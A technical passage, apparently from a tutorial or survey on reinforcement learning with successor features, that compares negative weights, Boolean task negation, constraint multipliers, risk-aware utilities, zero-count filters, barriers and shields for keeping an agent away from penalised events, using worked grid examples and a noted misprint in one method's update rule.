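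The agent can correct its predictions by continuing to learn $\psi$ from the same recursion, but this takes time, and penalised events occur along the way. On average, the agent slides once in every ten passes over the slippery cell. If it updates only the prediction for the step it has just taken, the first slide raises the food forecast at (2,1) alone, and the forecasts for earlier cells rise on later trips. The agent may never notice the opposite change. If the floor was slippery during training and has since dried, the agent keeps taking the top row and never visits the cell where it could learn that the danger has gone.

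An agent that represents the dynamics separately, like Nikulski and colleagues' agent, can respond faster. It could adjust to a polished floor without first sliding on it if someone measured the new slip probability and supplied it.

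## What would forbid an event more firmly than a negative weight?

A designer who wants an event never to happen has alternatives to a negative weight. Logically negating a task changes where the agent ends up, but may not change what it passes through on the way. A constraint replaces the negative weight with a limit, usually on the expected number of times the event happens. The firmest option is a filter, which rules out every course of action whose forecast contains the event at all, then compares the rewards expected from the rest. If the forecasts are exact, the event never happens, but the agent may be left with little it can do.

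### A minus sign is not the word "not"

In logic, "coffee and not coffee" is a contradiction that nothing can satisfy. If a designer adds a task that rewards coffee by 1 to a task that penalises it by 1, coffee gets a weight of 0 and the agent ignores it. An object that neither task rewards or penalises also has a weight of 0, so the conflict can't be detected from the combined weights.

The meaning of "and" also changes. As a logical task, "collect coffee and no food" is failed by an agent that picks up any food, but with weights (1, −1) the agent can make up for the food by collecting enough coffee. When a task has only negative weights, standing still gets the best possible score. The logical negation of "go to the food" is "go to some place other than the food", so an agent that stands still fails it.

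### Negating a task that ends at a goal

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, developed a way of combining tasks that follows the rules of logic. Each task consists of reaching one of several goal states, where the episode ends. All tasks share the same deterministic dynamics and use no discounting, and their rewards differ only at the goals. For all the logical rules to hold, each goal must also give one of two rewards, a high one if the goal is desirable in that task and a low one if it isn't.

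The negation of a task $M$ has the reward

$$r_{\text{not } M} = r_{\text{high}} + r_{\text{low}} - r_M$$

where $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the highest and lowest rewards that any task gives for the same state and action. Suppose wanted goals pay 2 and unwanted goals pay 0. Negation turns the 2 into $(2+0)-2 = 0$ and the 0 into 2, so every goal that was unwanted becomes wanted. A minus sign would have turned the 2 into −2 and left the 0 alone. "Or" takes the higher of two tasks' rewards at each goal and "and" takes the lower, so "coffee and not coffee" pays the low amount everywhere. This is the *empty task*, which wants no goal at all.

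To act on such tasks, the agent learns a separate value for each goal. During training, it receives a very large penalty for ending at a goal other than the one it is aiming at, so it learns how to reach all of them and not just the nearest. The formulas for "not", "and" and "or" then apply directly to these values. The agent picks the action with the highest value for any goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that this is GPI over a library with one policy per goal. In a grid of four rooms with a goal in the centre of each, an agent trained on two tasks could carry out all 16 that the four goals allow.

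None of this makes the agent avoid a negated goal on the way to another one. In the four-room grid, a goal ends the episode only if the agent chooses the action "stay" there. Walking across it gives a reward of −0.1, the same as any other step. An agent with the task "coffee and not food" would finish at the coffee, but in the small grid from earlier it would take the direct path through the food. With even a modest negative weight on food, it would go round. It would also go round if touching food ended the episode, but only because it could not reach the coffee otherwise.

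Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that the agent needs only two sets of values for each goal, one for tasks where that goal is desired and one for tasks where it isn't. Negation swaps the two. Their proof requires deterministic dynamics, and they give a counterexample with random dynamics. Suppose the short route to the coffee sometimes ends at the tea by accident, and the long route sometimes ends at the juice. The short route is better if tea is also desired, and the long one is better if juice is, so no single set of values for reaching the coffee suits both tasks. When dynamics are random, the number of policies the agent needs grows exponentially with the number of goals in the worst case.

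### Adding what happens on the way

Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, state flatly that the Boolean task algebra "cannot handle problems of avoidance", and they extend it with a ladder of penalties. Each rung is larger than the one below by a factor $C_p$. With $C_p = 20$ and their example of −0.1 for an ordinary step, the ladder is:

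| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −0.1 |
| Passing through an unwanted region | −2 |
| Passing through a forbidden region | −40 |
| Ending in a region that the task doesn't want | −40 |
| Ending outside the region the agent was aiming for | −800 |

In a deterministic world, $C_p$ is the most extra steps the agent will walk to avoid an unwanted region, here 20. It will walk up to 400 extra steps, or pass through up to 20 unwanted regions, to avoid a forbidden one.

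The ladder approximates a *lexicographic* order, which ranks options by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary does with letters. But its rungs are still finite penalties, so the agent goes through a forbidden region if the only way round is 500 steps longer. Leahy and colleagues intend something like this, since their agent prioritises reaching its goal and violates safety conditions as little as it can. This makes the method less flexible, because an agent that must respect forbidden regions has to train on the negated tasks directly instead of getting them from the negation formula.

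Another extension, the Skill Machines framework, changes what counts as a goal. As Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe it, the framework adds to the agent's state a record of which constraints the agent has already violated. Reaching the coffee without having touched food and reaching it after touching food are then different goals, and a task can include the first and exclude the second. This expresses avoidance along the whole route, but the agent has to learn how to reach goals in a larger set of states, and the designer has to name the constraints before that learning begins.

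### A limit instead of a price

SFT-CoP, a method from Feng and colleagues, lets the designer set a minimum level of safety, $\tau$. It scores the safety of each step with a function $c$, separate from the reward. For example, $c$ can be 1 on safe steps and 0 on unsafe ones. The agent should maximise its expected discounted total reward, $V_r$, among policies whose expected discounted total safety, $V_c$, is at least $\tau$. With this $c$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, a policy that is always safe has $V_c = 20$, so $\tau = 19.9$ allows at most 0.1 discounted unsafe steps in expectation.

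The safety function is a weighted sum of the same features as the reward, so the successor features forecast both. On a new task, the agent acts by

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \left\{ Q_r^{\pi_i}(s,a) + \tilde{\lambda}\, Q_c^{\pi_i}(s,a) \right\}$$

If $c$ is 1 minus the food feature and the task never ends, $Q_c$ equals a constant minus the penalised count. The constant is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison, and the result is ordinary GPI with a weight of $-\tilde{\lambda}$ on food. The agent therefore still uses a negative weight, but it works out the value from the limit, so the designer no longer has to specify it.

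To do this, it looks for the multiplier that solves

$$\min_{\lambda \geq 0} \; \max_i \; \left[ V_r^{\pi_i}(s) + \lambda\left(V_c^{\pi_i}(s) - \tau\right) \right]$$

It starts at $\lambda = 0$, finds the source policy with the highest total at the current $\lambda$, and adjusts $\lambda$ according to whether that policy meets the limit. It repeats this with smaller and smaller adjustments.

As printed, the adjustment is $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,(V_r - \tau)$, with negative results reset to zero and $\eta$ as the step size. This can't be right. The slope of the bracket above with respect to $\lambda$ is $V_c - \tau$, so the update needs the safety value:

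$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda - \eta\left(V_c^{\pi_i}(s) - \tau\right)\right)$$

The small grid shows the difference. The source policies are the straight walk, with 0.81 coffee and 0.9 food, and the detour, with 0.656 coffee and no food. Let each item of food score −1 for safety, and let $\tau = -0.1$. At $\lambda = 0$ the straight walk has the higher total but misses the limit by 0.8, so with $\eta = 0.1$ the multiplier rises to 0.08, then to 0.16 and 0.24. At 0.24 the detour has the higher total, and it meets the limit by 0.1, so the multiplier begins to fall. With shrinking steps it settles at 0.17, the switching penalty from earlier. With the printed formula, the first adjustment would be $-0.1 \times (0.81 + 0.1)$, which is negative, so the multiplier would stay at zero and the agent would keep walking through the food. The same error appears in the main text, the algorithm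 and the proof. It is almost certainly a misprint, because in the experiments the estimated multiplier led to fewer failures than a multiplier of zero.

Even the correct update doesn't guarantee that the agent stays within the limit. The agent estimates $\lambda$ from the source policies, but then follows a GPI policy that may behave differently from all of them. In the two-room example, each base policy grabs once and triggers one event. If the limit is one event, both policies meet it exactly, so the multiplier stays at zero. The GPI agent then grabs in both rooms and triggers two events. Re-estimating the multiplier in the second room doesn't help, because the new calculation allows one more event without counting the one that has already happened.

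Feng and colleagues' theorem doesn't exclude this, because it covers only the combined total of reward and safety. Write $Q_\lambda$ for reward value plus $\lambda$ times the amount by which the safety value exceeds $\tau$. Let $\lambda^*$ be the ideal multiplier for the new task, and let the subscript $i$ mark a source task. Their bound is

$$Q^{*}_{\lambda^*} - Q^{\pi}_{\tilde{\lambda}} \leq \min_i \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\lVert w_r - w_{r,i}\rVert + \phi_{\max}\lVert \lambda^* w_c - \lambda_i^* w_{c,i}\rVert + |\lambda^* - \tilde{\lambda}| + \epsilon(1+\tilde{\lambda})\Big) + 2\tau\,|\lambda^* - \lambda_i^*|$$

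The loss is small if some source task had similar rewards, similar safety weights and a similar ideal multiplier, and if the estimated multiplier and the forecasts are accurate. An error of 0.5 in the multiplier alone adds 20 to the bound on the loss at $\gamma = 0.95$.

### How the limit worked in practice

Feng and colleagues tested SFT-CoP in three simulated environments. The limits they set were mostly very strict:

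| Environment | Safety score | Required level $\tau$ | Discounted unsafe events allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-room grid | −0.1 per step in a trap | −0.000005 | 0.00005 |
| Two-jointed robot arm | −0.1 per step in an unsafe region | −0.1 | 1 |
| Wheeled robot in a room | −1 for entering a trap | −0.001 | 0.001 |

In the grid, the agent did 128 tasks of 20,000 steps each, and the values of three types of object changed between tasks. The arm learned to reach four targets and then had to reach eight others, with six unsafe regions around some of them. The mobile robot could press two buttons, one of which lay inside a trap. In its first task, the button in the trap was worth 4 and the safe one was worth 1.

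SFT-CoP generally had the fewest failures of all the methods, and its rewards rose as it saw more tasks. Two constrained methods that learned each task without transfer did badly in the time available. On the arm, one of them needed about 350,000 steps to find a safe policy, but each task allowed only 100,000. The comparison with ordinary successor features is less informative because that agent added the safety score to its reward. In the grid, a step in a trap lost it 0.1, while objects were worth up to 1 and the final goal 2, so walking through traps was often the best choice under that reward.

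Many of SFT-CoP's remaining failures came from exploration. In the grid, the agent made 12% of its moves at random. When Feng and colleagues turned off the random moves after the 64th task, the failures almost stopped. Stricter limits also led to fewer failures, as expected.

The limit still applies to an expectation, so a limit of 0.1 allows an immediate pickup on one trip in ten. A limit of zero would ban the event outright, but if the forecasts are slightly above zero for every policy, no policy meets the limit and the multiplier keeps growing.

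SafeDSR adjusts its multiplier from experience instead. Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, give the agent a budget $b$ and raise the multiplier after every episode whose cost exceeds it. In the two-room example, such an agent would notice that it had triggered two events instead of one, but only afterwards. Costs have their own weights on the successor features, so when hazards move, the agent can relearn those weights without relearning the forecasts. It adapted to new hazards within a few interactions, but the test was a simple two-dimensional maze. The budget was also far from a ban, because a limit of 5 at a cost of 1 per step let the agent spend several steps in the hazards.

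### Penalising unpredictability

Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, start from the complaint that an average hides rare disasters. Their agent maximises the *entropic utility* of its total reward $R$:

$$U_\beta[R] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\text{Var}[R]$$

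A negative $\beta$ makes the agent averse to risk. GPI provably keeps its guarantee for this utility if the agent also uses it to evaluate its base policies. The approximation on the right makes fast transfer possible. Besides $\psi$, the agent stores a matrix $\Sigma$ of the variances and covariances of the feature totals, and for any weights it computes $\psi \cdot w + \frac{\beta}{2} w^\top \Sigma\, w$. Since the weights enter the second term twice, their overall size now matters, and an agent with weights (10, −10) is more cautious than one with (1, −1).

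Variance is a poor stand-in for harm, because a certain harm has none. Suppose an event has a penalty of 10 and nothing else happens. With $\beta = -2$, the value that Gimelfarb and colleagues used in their grid experiment, an agent would evaluate it as follows:

| Probability of the event | Plain average | Average with variance term | Exact entropic utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.1 | −1.1 | −7.7 |
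| 10% | −1 | −10 | −8.8 |
| 50% | −5 | −30 | −9.7 |
| 100% | −10 | −10 | −10 |

With the variance term, the agent would rather trigger the event for certain than take a 50% chance of triggering it. The exact utility doesn't have this flaw, and it treats even a 1% chance as nearly as bad as certainty. But an agent can't compute it for new weights from a mean and a variance.

The experiments used unpredictable traps, which suit the method. On a four-room grid where traps went off with a small probability, the risk-averse agent's failures fell over the 128 tasks, while those of an ordinary successor-feature agent rose slightly. The risk-averse agent also earned less reward. On the robot arm, it had far fewer failures on the test targets. Feng and colleagues later ran the same method in a grid where the traps penalised the agent every time, and it didn't avoid them. They also added objects that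 gave a reward only 5% of the time, and the agent avoided these although they were harmless.

For the robot arm, Gimelfarb and colleagues trained a network to predict *distributional successor features*, which give a histogram of each feature's total instead of just its average. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an average food count of 0.1 can mean a one-in-ten chance of food on the next step or a certain pickup on about the 23rd, and these two cases have different histograms. The agent used only the mean and variance of each histogram, but a designer who wanted to forbid an event could look up the probability that its count is zero.

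### Permitting only forecasts of zero

An average is ambiguous for almost every value, but not at zero. If a feature is never negative, its expected total is zero only if the event has no chance of happening. A simple filter follows from this. In state $s$, the agent may use a pair of an action $a$ and a base policy $\pi_i$ only if

$$H^{\pi_i}(s,a) = 0$$

Among the permitted pairs, it takes the action from the one with the highest goal value. Suppose the forecasts are exact, the penalised feature is never negative, and at least one pair is permitted at the start. The penalised event then never happens, for the following reasons:

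1. Let the agent choose a permitted pair $(a, \pi_i)$. By the recursion for successor features, its count is the average of this step's feature plus $\gamma$ times $H^{\pi_i}(s', \pi_i(s'))$, the count from the next state onward.
2. This average is zero and none of its terms can be negative, so every term that has any chance of occurring is zero. The event therefore doesn't happen on this step.
3. The later count is zero too, whichever next state occurs. In that state, the pair consisting of $\pi_i$'s own action and $\pi_i$ is therefore permitted.
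4. The agent thus has at least one permitted pair in the next state. It may choose that one or a better one, and in either case the argument starts again from step 1.

The proof holds even when outcomes are random, and it doesn't depend on the weights, so a designer can multiply the goal weight by a million without weakening the ban. A penalty would have to grow with the goal weight. The agent also keeps a version of the GPI guarantee. The policy it was relying on always remains available, so by the original theorem's reasoning, the agent earns at least as much from goals as the best permitted pair at the start would have.

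In the small grid with the horizontal-first coffee-seeker, the only pair permitted at the start is going up and then following the coffee-seeker. The agent goes up, passes above the food and reaches the coffee in five steps, whatever the weights are.

### What the filter costs

With the vertical-first coffee-seeker, no pair is permitted at the start, because every known continuation crosses the food. If the library also contains a policy that stands still, some pairs are permitted again, but those available at the start all have a goal value of zero, so the agent may never leave the corner. The filter therefore depends on suitable base policies as much as a penalty does. With an unsuitable library, it still keeps the agent off the food but does not help it reach the coffee.

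The filter also doesn't account for how distant or unlikely an event is. On the larger grid, a new object appears in a random cell after each pickup, so a coffee-seeker that ignores food almost always has some chance of eventually hitting food. Its food count is then above zero for every action, and the filter excludes it altogether. An agent with a moderate penalty could use the coffee-seeker for most of the way and change course when food came near. For the delivery robot, even standing still has a collision count of 0.002, so the filter permits no action and the designer has to supply another rule.

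Learned forecasts cause more trouble because they are rarely exactly zero. Permitting any pair with a count below some tolerance, such as 0.02, would allow for this but break step 3 of the proof, because the average count over the possible next states can be small even when the count in one of them is large. At $\gamma = 0.95$, that tolerance would also admit a policy that is certain to trigger the event 78 steps later. The filter would exclude the policy one step on, but by then the agent may have no permitted alternative. A forecast that is wrongly zero is worse, because the filter then permits an action it should forbid.

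### Barriers, shields and rankings

A yes-or-no answer can be easier to learn than a number. In *Assured RL*, Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020) add a damage signal to the usual reward and have the agent learn which actions can lead to damage. They prove that certifying an action under a given policy amounts to finding the probability that the policy will make a forbidden transition. For a base policy, this is the same test as the filter's. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes the answer as a *barrier function*, which is 0 if the total damage is certain to stay within a budget of $k$ and minus infinity otherwise. With $k = 0$, a single damaging event exceeds the budget. The barrier has no discount factor, so an event 78 steps away counts as much as one on the next step.

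An agent can also learn an optimal barrier, which marks the actions after which *some* policy could still avoid all damage, whether or not that policy is in the library. Such a barrier would permit the first step of the detour in the vertical-first grid. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows that the agent can identify the unsafe actions independently of the reward. An agent using successor features could therefore learn the barrier once and use it to restrict GPI on every later task.

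However, it has to learn the barrier from damage. In the simplest case that Castellano and colleagues analyse, an agent repeatedly chooses among several machines and discards a machine the first time it does damage. The agent never discards a safe machine and eventually discards every unsafe one. But a machine that does damage 1% of the time takes 100 tries on average to expose, and each unsafe machine does damage once before the agent discards it. This is acceptable in a simulator, or when the damage is as minor as a scratch.

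*Shielding* puts a similar filter between an agent and its environment. As Leahy and colleagues describe it, the filter lets through only safe actions and gives the agent a negative reward whenever it intervenes. The methods they discuss encode the safety requirements in an abstract graph. The zero-count filter is a kind of shield that needs no such graph, because it uses the successor features of the base policies. A shield with a good model of the environment can permit more actions, since it doesn't depend on what those policies do.

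A lexicographic rule covers cases where every option carries some risk. The agent first finds the lowest penalised count among all its pairs, then picks the highest goal value among the pairs that share it. When some counts are zero, this rule is the same as the zero-count filter. The delivery robot would stand still, as it does under a very large penalty, even if moving added only one collision in a million trips. To prevent this, the designer can have the agent treat counts within a small margin of the lowest as equal. With a margin of 0.004, the robot would take the longer route, which has a count of 0.005, and never the short one, which has a count of 0.02, however much the deliveries were worth.
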